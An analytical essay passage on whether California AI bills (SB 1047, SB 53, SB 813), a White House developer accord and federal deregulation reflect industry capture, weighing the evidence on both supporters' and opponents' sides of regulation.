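SB 1047's stated aim was to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The claim that it was an attempt to protect large developers from small ones fails Carpenter and Moss's test. Most of the large developers that took a position opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Musk's support is weak evidence of an industry plot, since his company would have had to comply too.

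The partial weakening of the bill makes a better case for capture. Anthropic proposed amendments in July 2024, and legislators adopted several of them the next month, including one that dropped a planned state agency. Industry plainly helped to change the text. It is harder to say whether this harmed the public, because the agency might have been useful or might have written poor rules. The veto also gave many developers what they had asked for, but that does not show that their requests caused it. Governor Newsom's stated reason was that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

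Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed it, and the leading developers were already publishing safety plans. That fits the congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies like laws that require what they already do.

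The revenue threshold makes it hard to argue that the law was meant to drive out small competitors. One could argue instead that the law is too weak, since it does not require outside audits of developers. The bill also drew on the report of a working group co-led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic, but that is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the report. To show capture, a critic would need to find a stronger provision that the company had worked to remove.

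As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a similar scheme in which developers could opt in and the government would oversee the private bodies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) presented an earlier version of the idea. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

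Of these three bills, SB 813 carried the greatest risk of capture. Certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a lenient one could attract more of it. If a lenient certifier approved an unsafe model, people harmed by the model might find it harder to win compensation. Ball recognises the danger and includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Neither this risk nor Clark's part in the idea's history proves that developers arranged for the bill. Clark's part shows only that someone at a developer thought of something similar.

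The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot bankrupt a smaller rival. The developers' involvement is easy to show because they signed it, but it is harder to show that the accord moved policy away from the public interest. President Trump had already rejected new AI regulation, so the accord may have had no binding rule to replace.

The accord could still do harm if legislators later cite it as a reason to drop a bill that requires audits. How well the companies had kept their promises would then matter, but that can be hard to judge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to turn an earlier set of pledges into criteria that outsiders could check. One pledge was to empower "trust and safety teams", and its criterion was that a company empower a team it had explicitly mentioned. A promise to hire an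 independent auditor is more specific, but a company can easily keep it if the company decides what "independent" means.

### Whether the opponents of regulation are captured

Supporters of regulation often make the opposite accusation, that industry has captured the people who want fewer rules, and the same test applies. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers have given up safety oversight because they fear that a rival country will dominate AI. If he is right, policy has moved away from the public interest. But an official who weakens a rule because she fears China has not been captured unless the industry created or exploited that fear.

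There is good evidence that the AI industry has tried to capture regulation. Wei and colleagues found that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. According to a count they cite, industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Technology investors and OpenAI's president have given tens of millions of dollars to a campaign group that opposes a sponsor of state AI regulation.

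Birhane and colleagues count Trump's executive order against state AI laws as part of a wider retreat from oversight. If statutes are a guide to the public interest, as Carpenter suggests, the order went against that interest, because it opposed laws that elected state legislators had passed. Many companies also lobbied for relief from state laws. This case comes closer to capture than SB 1047 did, but Trump is hostile to many kinds of regulation and might have signed the order without any lobbying. His supporters could also reply that one national policy serves the public better than 50 state ones, although that argument would be stronger if there were a national law.

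Opponents of regulation also include sincere advocates whose arguments can serve commercial interests. Dickinson distrusts new technology laws partly because he expects large companies to capture them. He could hold that view without any financial motive, but a company that wants no rules at all can still use his article. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He may well believe this, but venture capitalists can also profit from light regulation.

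An accusation of capture can itself be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture when the complaint serves their interests. They also cite research on Boston, where the claim that regulators had been captured helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire business.

Better records would make accusations on either side easier to test. If legislatures published each draft of a bill and a list of the private meetings held about it, outsiders could see which clauses changed after which meetings. Even then, a clause might have changed after a developer's visit because the developer had found a real mistake.
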